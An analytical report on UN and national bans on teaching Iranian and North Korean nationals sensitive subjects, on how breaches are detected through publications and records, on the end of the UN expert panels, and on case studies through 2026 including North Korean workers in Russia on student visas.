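Two Iranians applying for the same nuclear engineering course could therefore get different decisions, depending on where an official thinks they will work afterwards. That prediction is hard to make during a visa application and hard for the applicant to disprove. The provision is wider than the UN clause because it covers petroleum engineers with no connection to enrichment, but narrower because it does not mention missiles.

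A student who gets a visa may still be subject to the American deemed-export rule. If a university shows controlled technology to a foreign national, even on campus, US law treats this as an export to that person's country, and the university may need a license. The rule concerns what the student will learn, so published textbook material needs no license, but the settings for a controlled machine might. The university has to recognize when it needs a license, often in the middle of a research project.

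The UN Security Council's *Report by the United States on concrete measures* (2017), UN document S/AC.49/2017/11, describes how these rules apply to North Koreans. An executive order bans the export of services to North Korea from the United States or by Americans anywhere. Specialized teaching of North Koreans "could constitute" such an export and would then need a license or an exemption. If the teaching also released controlled technology, the Commerce Department would restrict that release.

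Treating a lecture as an exported service covers teaching abroad, which student visa rules cannot reach. An American who teaches aeronautics in Pyongyang needs no American visa but is still exporting a service. It is less certain that the approach covers teaching a North Korean who lives in Ohio, because the service has to go to North Korea, and the words "could constitute" leave open whether it does.

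The same document mixes up two measures in UN resolution 2321. It discusses specialized teaching, the subject of paragraph 10, under paragraph 11, which suspends scientific cooperation, and has no separate entry for paragraph 10. The entry for paragraph 11 does not identify which American office would determine that a joint project is harmless or notify the sanctions committee.

### What changed after September 2025

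On 29 September 2025, within two days of the snapback, EU member governments removed the clause that had suspended the Iranian teaching ban since the nuclear deal. This made Article 21 apply again in all member states.

The Netherlands then had to replace its own rule, and the *Regeling van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken van 26 februari 2026* (Staatscourant, 2026) restored the exemption requirement from 6 March 2026, more than five months after the EU's decision. In the meantime, the ministry could still advise universities under the missile rules. The new order applies regardless of nationality, like the 2013 order, and again excludes bachelor's courses. It does not apply to people who were already enrolled or on whom the ministry had already given advice.

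In 2013 the Dutch government listed six narrow subject areas at a single university under its Iran rules because it wanted to cover only the most advanced knowledge. The 2026 list has fourteen entries, and the first eleven match the disciplines that the Security Council named only for North Korea. A master's student in Eindhoven working on advanced electrical engineering may now need an exemption under the Iran rules.

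The restored procedure gives applicants a firmer position. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *How do I apply for an exemption from the knowledge embargo*, they submit their degrees, grades, publications and proof of funding, and usually hear within eight weeks. Officials may search public sources or interview applicants at an embassy. The outcome is now a decision, so anyone refused can object within six weeks. The desk checks each application against the sanctions on North Korea, Iran and Belarus and those over Ukraine. In 2021 ministers had said they could not extend the screening to Russia, because no UN or EU sanctions provided a basis for it.

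Norway also revised its rules around this time, though not because of the snapback. Its foreign ministry issued a guide to technology exports, *Veileder for eksport av teknologi*, in August 2025, before the sanctions returned. In late 2025 the government amended the export regulations, citing a more serious threat. According to Brækhus, it replaced the term "knowledge transfer" with the more precise "technology transfer" and added an exemption for basic research. It also exempted transfers inside Norway to citizens of EU, European Economic Area and NATO countries, so nationality matters again, though in a different way.

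The institution still makes the first assessment. NTNU's *Control of knowledge transfer* tells staff that the university itself must judge how sensitive its knowledge is. The higher-education directorate, HK-dir, warns in *Export control of technology transfer and international sanctions*, updated in February 2026, that some states place their own citizens in advanced research environments.

Britain had less to rebuild when the Iran sanctions returned because it had kept ATAS running after they lapsed. The Foreign Office was already screening postgraduates and researchers in sensitive subjects.

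### Nationality rules or individual assessment

A nationality rule fits the Council's wording, since both teaching bans concern "nationals". It is also predictable and easy to apply, because an admissions officer can check a passport more easily than an applicant's contacts in Isfahan. A government that wants knowledge from abroad can put pressure on its own citizens, or on their families at home, more easily than on foreigners. If Haugstøyl described Tehran's policy correctly, an honest Iranian student might be forced to pass on knowledge, and no interview beforehand would reveal it.

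But nationality is a poor indicator of that risk. The Dutch rule restricted a professor who had worked in Groningen for fifteen years, and would have allowed in any non-Iranian whom Iran had recruited. So the appeal court's finding that the exclusion was ineffective seems fair.

Under the Dutch nationality rule, the minister refused exemptions to seven of the nine students who needed one. Under the later screening, officials flagged about ten of more than 750 people, or a little over 1%. The two groups are not comparable, because the first consisted only of Iranians and the second included everyone in the listed fields. Still, the second figure suggests that serious concerns are rare even in missile-related research, and that a state can screen for them without closing a field to an entire nationality.

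Assessing people individually takes more work than banning a nationality, and some of that work falls on the applicants. Hundreds of students and researchers had to submit documents so that officials could identify about ten. In Britain the checks have delayed people with no suspected link to any weapons program. Individual assessment may also produce much the same result as a nationality ban, only more slowly. PST gave advice on individual cases, but its spokesman's reasoning would have counted against almost any talented Iranian.

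The Dutch desk tries to avoid this. It asks applicants to cover their passport photo, and uses information that might reveal ethnicity only to judge whether they have a personal, academic or professional network in Iran. Iranians have such networks more often than others, so the screening still affects them more. But a network is at least more closely related to the actual risk than nationality is, and a professor who no longer has contacts in Iran can show that.

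Individual assessment is the better design for Iranian students, provided that those refused are given reasons and can appeal. The same does not hold for North Korean students, because the ban on teaching them, unlike the Iranian one, is binding. The Dutch exemption system also covers the North Korea sanctions, but a minister could not lawfully use it to admit a North Korean to a listed course without the sanctions committee's agreement.

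## How breaches are detected, and who still looks for them

Visa screening and exemption procedures cover only people who apply for a visa or an exemption. A professor can coach a North Korean colleague by email without applying for either, so if the coaching breaks a ban, someone has to find out afterwards.

Smuggled objects are easier to trace. In 2014 South Korea recovered the wreckage of several North Korean drones. The UN Panel of Experts' *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2017) reports that investigators traced one of them to a Beijing manufacturer, learned that it came from a set of seven and identified some of the middlemen. The people involved gave contradictory accounts of the sale, but the wreckage proved that the drone had reached North Korea.

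A lecture leaves no physical debris, and often no invoice or customs form. Elizabeth Rosenberg, a former US Treasury official who helped oversee the North Korea sanctions, said in NPR's *Open Scientific Collaboration May Be Helping North Korea Cheat Nuclear Sanctions* (2018) that customs enforcement and banking restrictions are poorly suited to stopping knowledge that passes between people. Officials can stop a ship before it docks, but the usual traces of teaching, such as a thesis or a joint paper, appear after the learning is over. By then, as 38 North pointed out, the recipient may have sent the knowledge to others electronically.

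The same trace can also be stronger evidence of a breach under one ban than under another. A doctoral thesis in aerospace engineering by a North Korean national is nearly enough to show a breach of the teaching ban. A joint paper shows cooperation, but it doesn't show whether a government had cleared the project, and outsiders have no list of cleared projects to check. The paper is weakest as evidence of forbidden technical assistance, because the published text is in the public domain and nobody recorded the advice that went into it.

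| Method | What it can show | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Publication databases | Who wrote with whom, on what subject and when | Unpublished work, and journals outside the database |
| University websites and theses | Where someone studied or worked, and the exact topic | Short placements, and pages the university removes |
| Visa and enrolment records | Nationality, course and dates | Online teaching, and teaching by a country's nationals abroad |
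| Conference lists | Who attended and how to reach them | What they talked about |
| State media | Delegations and agreements that a government wants to advertise | Anything it prefers to hide |
| Tips from governments | Intelligence that outsiders cannot collect | The evidence behind the tip |
| Letters to institutions | An admission, a denial or an explanation | Whatever the institution does not know or will not admit |

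### The 2018 co-authorship study

Publication databases are the most productive of these sources for outsiders, because scientists sign their papers and name their employers. In *North Korea's International Scientific Collaborations*, Pollack and LaFoy (2018) used several existing databases to build a dataset of papers that North Korean scientists had written with foreign colleagues between 1958 and April 2018. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, part of the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, published the study. Pollack was a scholar at the institute, and LaFoy was an independent researcher.

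Jaura's *New Report Warns of the Perils of Scientific Collaborations with North Korea* gives a total of 1,139 collaborations, while NPR reported that the researchers analyzed 1,304 papers. Neither explains the difference. Both give 913 collaborations with Chinese scientists, which is 80% of the first total or 70% of the second. Germany came second with 139, many of them on lasers, followed by the United States with 16, Australia with 14 and Romania with 13. Some papers had authors from three countries and count towards two of these figures.

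Pollack then read the abstracts of hundreds of papers to decide which ones mattered. In an initial evaluation, Pollack and LaFoy flagged at least 100 papers as having "identifiable significance" for dual-use technology, weapons of mass destruction or other military purposes. They grouped the subjects into fifteen areas, including carbon composites, precision machine tools, satellite navigation and cybersecurity. They put some joint work with Americans on satellite images in a category called "Possible Concern".

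This standard leaves a lot to the reader's judgment. In one flagged subject, heavy vehicles, a 2016 paper by North Korean and Chinese engineers described a steering system for long trucks as a way to prevent accidents. A truck specialist told NPR that extra steerable axles are too heavy and costly for commercial haulage, but North Korea's largest missile carriers have them. Human reading helped here, because a search for words like "missile" or "warhead" would have missed the paper.

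Human reviewers also mistake harmless papers for suspicious ones. Kee Park, a Harvard neurosurgeon who has often traveled to North Korea, gave NPR the example of infectious disease research, which requires growing bacteria, as does making biological weapons. If that overlap is enough to flag a paper, most tuberculosis research is suspect.

The number of suspect papers depends heavily on the threshold. About 100 papers were "of concern", or 8 to 9% of the dataset depending on which total is right, but the researchers believed that about half of the papers, which would be several hundred, could have direct or indirect military applications. A government that investigated all of the larger group would spend most of its time on ordinary engineering. An abstract cannot show whether a paper involved a real transfer of know-how, so someone would have to ask the co-authors what they had shared.

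A flagged paper may also have been legal. The list of concerns includes work on uranium purification that North Koreans published with Romanian colleagues in 1991 and 1992, long before the UN imposed any sanctions on North Korea. The Council suspended scientific cooperation only in November 2016. Only three of the fifteen areas have date ranges that continue into 2017 or 2018: biology, some materials science, and damping technology, which reduces vibration in missiles and spacecraft. Papers from the decade before the suspension could still have breached the ban on technical assistance, but only if they involved help with a prohibited item. Pollack and LaFoy wrote only that some of the activities "may be contrary" to sanctions. They also asked governments to agree on common guidelines, since each currently decides for itself which research to stop.

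The dataset has gaps too. The researchers expected to find Indian co-authors but found none, and Japan and Russia barely appear, although all three countries had known academic or industrial ties with North Korea. According to the study, as Jaura quoted it, the source databases may cover these countries poorly, or the ties may have taken forms the search did not capture. The low count for Russia is therefore poor evidence that Russian institutes avoided North Korean scientists.

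### Later searches

Newer searches cover narrower subjects and have many of the same problems. For 38 North's *North Korea's International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), Hyuk Kim searched the Scopus database for about 800 technical terms taken from North Korea's national standards and the index of an AI textbook. He found 161 publications from 2017 to 2023, with co-authors from at least twelve countries.

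He first had to correct entries that listed South Korean institutions as North Korean. His keywords included general statistical methods, such as principal component analysis, which researchers use in nearly every field, so some of the papers are barely about AI. He accepted this to miss fewer relevant papers.

Searching only the years after the suspension does not fully solve the problem of dates. One 2017 paper with an author at an American university looks like a clear breach, but the joint work may have ended before the Council acted. The same four authors had published a similar paper in 2016 with much the same Chinese funding, and the 2017 date may reflect only how long journals take to publish.

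International databases cover a small part of North Korean science. King's College London's *North Korean scientists chemical and biological weapons programmes* cites a count of 318 North Korean articles in the Web of Science, most of them written with foreigners. The King's researchers collected more than 29,000 papers published inside North Korea and found 33 of potential interest, 24 through a list of key terms and nine through their topics. In most cases there was no further information about who wrote them or the organizations involved. The collection is also incomplete, since 38 North's *North Korea’s Science and Technology Journals* (2022) describes the 40 journals available abroad as only a fraction of the country's scientific output.

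Domestic papers are more useful for judging what North Korea can do than for finding out who taught it, though they can contain signs of foreign links. 38 North found what may be product codes of American microcircuits in nuclear papers in Kim Il Sung University's journal, but warned that any resemblance to real products could be a coincidence. 38 North's *Project Anthracite* (2026) describes a search of more than 30,000 machine-translated patents, along with journal articles, for signs of skills and industrial processes useful for chemical weapons. A patent for a chemical process is evidence of skill, but it is weak evidence of a breach of these bans unless it names a foreign partner.

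Other researchers study the pattern of relationships instead of single papers. *Assessing Intangible Technology Transfer in North Korea's Nuclear International Collaboration Networks* (Baxter, Hastings and colleagues, 2023) uses several thousand journal articles in nuclear-related fields to study how North Korea sought know-how through its research contacts. A network map can identify a scientist who connects two otherwise separate groups, which is a good reason to look at that person first, but it cannot show what passed between them.

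### Records, tips and letters

Searches for joint papers miss students who publish alone or not at all, but a thesis or a university's staff page can identify them. One of the North Korean authors in Kim's AI study had earned his doctorate at Northeastern University in China, and an investigator can use a record like that to identify both the training and the teacher. Conference records are useful mainly for linking people to one another. Contact details from scientific events in Italy helped 38 North find the email address that several North Korean scholars shared.

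Visa and enrolment records would be the best evidence of breaches of the teaching ban, because they show both nationality and subject. But normally only the host government and the university can see them, and these are the two parties that may have broken the rules. The records also show the course a student signed up for, which may differ from the student's later laboratory work.

Investigators sometimes learn of possible breaches from public announcements. In September 2016, Russia's embassy in Pyongyang posted on social media that Russia's defense ministry had invited a North Korean military delegation to an arms forum. The UN Panel of Experts wrote to Russia, concerned that the delegates might use the event to arrange military cooperation or collect technical data sheets. Russia replied that the sanctions did not cover their attendance. Because the post left no doubt about the trip,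 the two sides disagreed only about what the sanctions prohibited.

Tips can be much larger. One government gave the investigators a list of 161 joint studies or papers since 2017 (by coincidence the same number as in Kim's later AI search), according to the UN Panel of Experts' *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2021). The panel said the topics "may include" prohibited technologies and was still considering the information. A tip on this scale saves years of searching, but the government sending it has chosen which papers to include and may have been more interested in its rivals' universities than in its own.

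The panel also wrote to 37 universities that Kim Il Sung University had named as "sister universities". By early 2021 nine had answered, all saying that they had no exchanges with the North Korean university and had found no violation. This is weak evidence in either direction, because the list included former partners and a North Korean university has reasons to exaggerate its foreign ties. The panel could not compel replies, and the 28 universities that had not yet answered may have been hiding something or may just have ignored the letter.

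Governments were often no more responsive. When the panel published its 2017 report, it was still waiting for replies from Mozambique, Sri Lanka, Sudan and several others about suspected military deals. It had reminded 134 states to report on how they were carrying out resolution 2270, and 116 had still not done so. But governments occasionally disclose violations in their national reports. Uganda reported that North Koreans were training its air force pilots and technicians under a contract that ran until March 2018, and the panel told Uganda that this was a violation. A government that believes its contract is lawful may describe it openly, so investigators have reason to keep asking for reports even when most reveal little.

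### The end of the UN panels

The UN Panel of Experts on North Korea combined all these methods and could write to any government on the Security Council's behalf. By 2021 it was investigating North Korean academics' work with foreign institutes, focusing on studies that could help weapons of mass destruction programs. It advised governments to check both the subject and the sponsor of an academic exchange.

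On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the yearly extension of the panel's mandate, which ran out on 30 April. China abstained and the other thirteen members voted in favor, according to Security Council Report's *May 2024 Monthly Forecast* (2024). Russia had wanted the Council to put a time limit on the sanctions, and its diplomats argued that the panel had come to serve Western policy. 38 North's *UN Panel of Experts* (2024) gives a blunter explanation, that the panel "witnessed too much". This inference about Russia's motive is reasonable, since the panel had been looking into reports that Russia was buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine.

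Politics had always affected the panel. In 2018 a dispute between Russia and the United States kept one of its reports from being published, according to Jaura, who cites Foreign Policy. But the panel's mixed membership was also useful, because a Russian and a Chinese expert signed the 2017 report along with their colleagues, so Moscow and Beijing could not easily dismiss it as Western propaganda.

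A separate UN panel of experts covered Iran from 2010 until the nuclear deal took effect. In Resolution 1929, the Security Council asked the panel to examine how states were carrying out the measures "decided" in the Iran resolutions, especially cases of non-compliance. The clause on teaching Iranians fell outside that mandate because it was only a request. The panel's reports dealt mainly with procurement, shipping and arms transfers. The best-documented cases involving training or expert visits came from other sources. IAEA inspectors looked into Vyacheslav Danilenko's lectures, Norwegian prosecutors pursued the microscope visits in Trondheim, and journalists uncovered the 2024 delegation to Russia.

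The snapback formally revived the Iran panel in September 2025. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed experts for it, but they were never approved, according to the Associated Press. Russia and China vetoed a one-year extension on 17 September 2026, ending the panel before it had begun work. Eleven members voted for the extension, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained.

The Russian ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, repeated Moscow's objection to the snapback and said the panel therefore had no legal basis. He added that Russia and China had urged Washington not to force a vote that could only raise tensions. China made a similar appeal against "political confrontation", Anadolu reported. The American deputy ambassador, Jennifer Locetta, replied that the two countries wanted to suppress reporting on their own dealings with Iran. She said the Council would lose its main source of impartial evidence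 on violations, and noted that expert appointments for Yemen and the Central African Republic had also stalled.

Russia's argument is consistent with its view of the Iran sanctions, but it cannot explain the 2024 veto, because Russia had voted for the North Korea sanctions and nobody disputed that they were in force. The American accusation is therefore more convincing for North Korea than for Iran, though Russia could easily have both motives.

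After the vote, the United States said it would stop trying to set up the panel and would instead focus on appointing a chair for the Iran committee and updating its sanctions lists. Both tasks are useful, but neither gives anyone the job of reading theses or writing to universities.

### The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team

In October 2024, eleven governments created the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) as a partial substitute for the old panel on North Korea. Its members are Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The team collects evidence of sanctions breaches and publishes reports outside the UN. It notifies states of upcoming reports, which gives them a chance to respond and partly replaces the old panel's letters.

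The team has no UN mandate, as Russia and North Korea object, but this matters less than they suggest. Any government may publish what it knows about a breach of sanctions, alone or with others, and the underlying bans bind states regardless of who monitors compliance. The lack of a mandate does weaken the team in practice. The Council had urged all states to cooperate with the panel, but it has passed no resolution asking anyone to respond to the MSMT. The team's members are also limited to the United States and its close partners, so a government that the team accuses can more easily call the report partisan.

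In return, the team can publish without Russian or Chinese consent, so a report like the one blocked in 2018 would now come out. Its members can also check their own visa, enrolment and export-license records, if they choose to pool them. The team has far less access to China, where the great majority of North Korea's known co-authors work. It is unclear how closely Beijing follows these researchers. Rosenberg thought senior Chinese officials might not have known what their university researchers were doing.

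States might form a similar team for Iran after the September veto. The Associated Press named France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States as possible members, and the French ambassador said his country would study how to ensure that states enforce the sanctions. Such a team could track Iranian students in Western laboratories fairly well, but it would have much more difficulty finding Iranian engineers who train in Russia.

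## How well the bans held against North Korea

The UN panel's investigators found many suspicious exchanges with North Korea, but few that clearly broke the bans on specialized training or scientific cooperation. To prove a breach, they needed an admission from the host or documents confirming the facts, and a ban that plainly covered the exchange when it happened. Several of the best-known exchanges took place before 2016. Until then, the teaching ban was only a request, and scientific cooperation had not been suspended.

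| Case | Period | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Space science courses in India | 1996–2015 | Suspected breach, which India disputes |
| Nuclear research at Dubna, Russia | Until March 2015 | Suspected breach |
| Licensed truck production in North Korea | 2006–2010 | Probably lawful |
| North Korean military instructors in Angola and Uganda | 2016 | Proven breach |
| Physics students in Italy | 2016 | Suspected breach, ended at the panel's request |
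| Engineering students in Romania | 2016 | No clear breach |
| Biology students in Sweden | 2017 | Lawful on the known facts |
| Language students in Vladivostok | 2017 | Lawful |
| Joint papers with Chinese universities | Since 2017 | Suspected breaches |
| Degree and university agreements with Russia | 2026 | Lawful in themselves |
| Workers in Russia on student visas | Up to 2026 | Well-documented breach of the ban on North Korean labor, suspected breach of the technical-assistance ban |

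### Before 2016

The Centre for Space Science and Technology Education in Asia and the Pacific, a UN-affiliated school in the Indian city of Dehradun, runs nine-month postgraduate courses. In 2016, the UN Panel of Experts reported that North Korea had joined the centre in 1996 and sent more than 30 people there. One of them, Paek Chang-Ho, studied satellite communications in 1999–2000. The Security Council later sanctioned him for his role in launching the Unha-3 rocket in December 2012. His course broke no ban because the UN had not yet imposed sanctions on North Korea, but the later bans were meant to keep out students like him.

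Two North Koreans were studying at the center when the panel investigated, one of them from the National Aerospace Development Administration (NADA), North Korea's space agency. The center had canceled the places of four others who were due to start in August 2015. It told the panel that it checked applicants against the UN sanctions list. That check would not have stopped Paek, because the UN did not list him until more than a decade after his course.

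The panel read the syllabi and concluded that attending two courses was a prohibited missile-related activity. One course included material on launch vehicles and on attitude control, which keeps a craft pointed the right way. The other covered satellite navigation receivers, at a time when North Korea was trying to use satellite navigation to make its missiles more accurate.

India replied that the courses taught basic principles from open sources, and that students could not become experts in so short a time. Its foreign ministry called the charge "baseless and without any merit", according to The Hindu's *India rejects charge on institute's ties with North Korea*. The panel considered that specialized teaching can include basic principles and open-source material. That view fits the wording of the teaching ban, which does not exempt material in the public domain.

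But in 2015 the teaching ban was only a request, so the UN Panel of Experts relied instead on North Korea's duty to suspend all missile-related activity. On that reasoning, North Korea broke the resolutions by sending the students, but India did not necessarily break them by teaching the students. India changed its practice anyway, and by early 2017 it had told the panel that it had taken measures to keep North Koreans out of any course their weapons programs could use.

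The Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) at Dubna, near Moscow, is an intergovernmental laboratory that North Korea helped to found in 1956. Katsuhisa Furukawa, who had investigated North Korea sanctions for the UN, said there was evidence that North Koreans had done research at Russian nuclear facilities in violation of the sanctions, according to UPI (2016). Russian authorities replied that the work was "not related to nuclear weapons research". At the time, the only binding ban on sharing knowledge covered technical assistance, so the research would have breached it only if it involved help with a prohibited item. Neither side has publicly identified such an item.

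A separate, better-documented problem at Dubna involved North Korea's representative on the institute's governing committee, Ri Je-Son, a nuclear official whom the UN had sanctioned in July 2009. The institute listed him as "Li Je Sen". From 2010 until March 2015, two diplomats from the North Korean embassy in Moscow attended meetings on his behalf. The UN Panel of Experts concluded that states should freeze the diplomats' assets and ban them from traveling. This was a failure to apply the sanctions on individuals, and it is not evidence of what North Korean physicists learned in the laboratories.

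Sources differ on why the arrangement ended. JINR's *Democratic People’s Republic of Korea (DPRK)* states that the institute's member governments suspended North Korea in November 2015 for failing to comply with its charter, which reserves research results for peaceful purposes. UPI, citing the Japanese news agency Jiji Press, reported that North Korea had stopped paying its annual membership fee in early 2015. The last North Korean specialists had left by 31 March, almost eight months before the suspension, which fits the unpaid fee somewhat better. The Council did not adopt the binding teaching ban or the cooperation suspension until 2016, so neither could have ended the arrangement.

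A lawful deal could also help the armed forces. From 2006 to 2010 a Russian truck company had a joint venture in North Korea. The company delivered 156 truck kits and licensed its technical specifications for assembly and production. In April 2016 North Korean state media showed an anti-aircraft missile system on a truck. The UN Panel of Experts concluded that the truck came from the same plant. Russia replied that the contract had ruled out military use and that the sanctions did not cover trucks at the time. Russia is probably right about the law, but North Korea kept the knowledge of how to build the truck after the contract ended.

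Some organizations reacted quickly when asked. On 12 October 2015 the International Astronautical Federation, a worldwide association of space organizations, approved NADA as a member. It reversed the decision four days later because of information from the panel.

### Students and joint research after 2016

When the teaching ban became binding in March 2016, the European universities that the UN Panel of Experts contacted mostly moved their North Korean students to other subjects instead of sending them home.

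Physicists from Kim Il Sung University were studying at the International Centre for Theoretical Physics and the International School for Advanced Studies in Italy. Their subjects included high-energy physics, which the panel thought could fall under the ban on "advanced physics". Both institutions followed the panel's recommendation to move current and future North Korean students to mathematics. This was a reasonable way to comply, since the Council has not listed mathematics as a banned subject, but a physicist who switches to mathematics may still have access to the same colleagues and library.

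Four North Koreans at the Politehnica University of Bucharest had been studying materials science and telecommunications technology. Romania reported that all four moved to a course on machinery for agriculture and food after resolution 2270. Romania may have been stricter than the resolution required, because the Council did not name advanced materials science or advanced electrical engineering until November 2016. But the Council also named advanced mechanical engineering then, which could cover a sufficiently advanced course on farm machinery.

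The panel was also investigating two doctoral students at Uppsala University in Sweden, who were reportedly studying biology. Their studies seem to have been lawful under the teaching ban, which covers nuclear activities and delivery systems but not biological weapons.

The panel then looked at the North Korean side. One government told it that four institutions were the main suppliers of staff to the nuclear and missile programs: Kim Il Sung University, Kim Chaek University of Technology, Pyongsong College of Science and the National Defense University. Some of them had agreements with at least four universities in China and two in Russia. When the panel asked how the universities were applying the ban, the answers were uneven:

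- Far Eastern Federal University in Vladivostok replied that all its North Korean students were in the humanities, mainly Russian language and literature.
- Pacific National University, also in Russia's Far East, replied that it was acting "according to the resolutions" and gave North Koreans no prohibited courses or research.
- The panel had received no information from the Chinese universities by the time it reported in early 2017.

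An agreement between universities is not by itself a breach, since they may use it only for language courses. If the Vladivostok university described its students accurately, it was doing nothing wrong. However, the panel published these replies as it received them, and a university's description of its own courses is weak evidence.

Most of North Korea's known co-authors work in China. The 2018 co-authorship study mainly flagged subjects whose joint papers ended before 2017, so it is less relevant to compliance than the list of 161 joint studies since 2017 that one government gave the panel.

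Many of those studies breached the cooperation suspension, regardless of their subject, if governments never cleared them. Without the clearance records, the papers remain suspected breaches, because governments may have cleared them or the authors may have finished the work before November 2016.

In 2022 the UN Panel of Experts found that North Korea was still seeking know-how through joint research. A later midterm report suggested that North Korea might also be using students abroad to obtain weapons-related technology, according to The Statesman's *North Korea at final stage for nuclear test, made progress in missiles*. Much of what the panel wrote about universities was similarly tentative.

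### Help with weapons

The evidence is much stronger for military training, though in most of these cases North Koreans were the teachers. Uganda openly reported its air force training contract. Angola told the UN Panel of Experts during a visit in September 2016 that twelve North Koreans were teaching its presidential guard martial arts and parade drill, under an arrangement dating from around 1990. The panel warned Angola that continuing would violate resolution 2270. Namibia admitted that two North Korean companies had been involved in building a munitions factory. One of them, the arms dealer KOMID, had been under UN sanctions since 2009. These deals earned North Korea money, but they are not evidence that it learned anything from abroad.

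The most important suspected transfer to North Korea involves a rocket engine. In March 2017 North Korea tested a new liquid-fuel engine, which appeared to power its Hwasong-12 missile and the first stage of the Hwasong-14, its first intercontinental missile. One government told the UN Panel of Experts that the engine could derive from the RD-250, a Soviet design once produced in what is now Ukraine. Ukraine agreed that the North Korean engine very likely contained some RD-250 components.

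Experts at the Ukrainian design office and factory said nobody could adapt such an engine within two years "without design and technological support". A senior Russian legislator claimed that Ukrainian specialists had been helping North Korea for years. The panel asked Russia for the specialists' names and received no reply. Ukraine denied any dealings with North Korea. It said production had stopped in 1991 and it had delivered all the flight-ready engines to Russia. The United States judged that North Korea could make the engines itself.

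If a foreign engineer helped after October 2006, that was a serious breach of the technical-assistance ban, because a missile engine is a prohibited item and design advice counts as assistance. But the panel did not identify the engineer, the country or the date. North Korea might also have obtained engines or drawings in the 1990s, when it was buying other Soviet missile technology and no ban applied.

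### Russia since 2024

In June 2024, Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong Un signed a strategic partnership treaty in Pyongyang. Article 10 commits the two countries to exchanges and joint research in science and technology, including space, biology, peaceful nuclear energy, artificial intelligence and information technology. Article 12 adds education, health and agriculture.

The promise to cooperate in Russia's treaty with North Korea does not in itself breach the suspension of scientific cooperation, but Russia cannot authorize some of the promised work alone. Space and nuclear projects with North Korean state bodies need prior approval from the sanctions committee, which includes the United States. Russia could approve most biology projects itself, as long as it notified the committee. Where the treaty and the sanctions conflict, the sanctions take priority under Article 103 of the UN Charter.

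Russia voted for the North Korea resolutions and has not renounced them, but Putin said during his 2024 visit that the Council should revise the restrictions. In their treaty, the two countries also oppose "unilateral" coercive measures, a term that does not cover sanctions the Council adopted. North Korea rejects the resolutions altogether.

Academic cooperation between Russia and North Korea grew quickly in the autumn of 2026. *North Korea, Russia ink deal to recognize university degrees* (Sokolin, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed to recognize each other's degrees and qualifications at a forum of university rectors in Pyongyang on 29 September. More than 70 universities took part. *От признания дипломов до взаимодействия вузов* (Rossiyskaya Gazeta, 2026) reports that, in the same days, Kim Il Sung University signed separate agreements with St. Petersburg State University and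 Novosibirsk State University, and Russia's Presidential Academy signed one with North Korea's Academy of National Economy.

Konstantin Mogilevsky, the Russian deputy minister who signed the degree agreement, expected it to make joint scientific projects easier and encourage exchanges of teachers and young researchers. Kim Jong Un told Kim Il Sung University on 30 September to develop ties with well-known foreign universities and research institutes. The two countries' education ministers met in Pyongyang the following month to discuss more exchanges, according to Yonhap's *N. Korea, Russia discuss ways to expand exchanges in education* (2026).

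Most of what Russia and North Korea have announced so far looks lawful. Recognizing a degree does not involve teaching. The Presidential Academy plans a course for North Korean civil servants in 2027, but ordinary public administration is neither a sensitive discipline nor scientific cooperation. The agreements with St. Petersburg and Novosibirsk are more doubtful. Because Kim Il Sung University is a state institution, the first joint research project under either agreement would need at least a Russian finding and a notice to the committee. A physics doctorate for a North Korean in either city would probably breach the teaching ban. The Russian announcements do not mention findings, notices or restrictions on subjects.

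The UN ban allows non-medical scientific cooperation with North Korea if it is cleared through one of the two approval procedures, but people sometimes treat every contact as illegal. The Odessa Journal, for example, reported that a North Korean science delegation had met Russia's science minister and visited Moscow State University and the Russian Academy of Sciences, and said that the UN prohibits all scientific cooperation except for medical purposes. The visit may still have been a breach if it included joint scientific work that nobody had cleared.

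Mogilevsky said that more than 240 North Koreans studied in Russia in the last academic year (Ananyeva, 2026, *Россия и КНДР заключили соглашение о взаимном признании образования*). The number who entered the country as students is probably far higher. In September 2026 the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team concluded, in *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions*, that the Russian government had created a student visa scheme to disguise North Korean workers. The team estimated that between 15,000 and 30,000 North Koreans were working in Russia at the end of 2025.

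Some of them make military drones in factories at Alabuga, an industrial zone in Tatarstan. Meduza's *Up to 25,000 North Koreans may be making military drones in Russia* (2026), which also draws on the team's findings, reports that as many as 25,000 may work in drone production. That figure would be nearly all the workers in the team's higher estimate, so it is best read as an upper limit.

A separate investigation by Global Rights Compliance, a legal foundation based in The Hague, supports the central finding. The foundation reported in October 2026 that a network of Russian brokers, backed by Pyongyang, was bringing in North Korean workers on student visas. One workplace was a factory that makes military rations, according to The Straits Times' *Moscow, Pyongyang back network sending workers to Russian factories, report says* (2026). The foundation's lead investigator, Dylan Carter, said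 brokers openly advertised brigades of these workers online, thinly disguised as educational exchange, according to Nasz Dziennik's *Rosja na masową skalę rekrutuje pracowników z Korei Płn* (2026). The price was up to 150,000 rubles (about $1,800) per person.

These jobs break a different sanction. In 2017 the Council barred states from letting North Koreans earn income on their territory and required them to send existing workers home by the end of 2019. Work in a ration factory does not breach the teaching ban, and neither does a fake enrolment, since someone who enters on a student visa and never attends a class has received no specialized teaching.

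Military drones are arms, so the technical-assistance ban covers training related to making them. A factory could hardly put North Koreans on a drone assembly line without training them. A worker who fits the same part all day would learn much less than one who tests engines or fixes faults in the guidance system, but thousands of workers could together take home knowledge of much of the production process.

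The visa scheme also funds weapons. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team estimated that each worker in Russia earns about $7,500 a year, which comes to roughly $110 million to $225 million for 15,000 to 30,000 workers. The North Korean government takes 80 to 90% of overseas workers' wages. Russia and North Korea reject the team's authority, but there is also evidence for the visa scheme from other sources.

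### Whether cooperation fell

There is no good measure of North Korea's scientific contacts before and after 2016. The 161 joint studies since 2017 in the government tip average about 40 a year, compared with about 20 a year over the sixty years in the 2018 study. The comparison cannot show that cooperation grew, because the two counts used different methods and the longer average includes decades in which North Koreans published very little abroad. But it does not suggest that cooperation collapsed.

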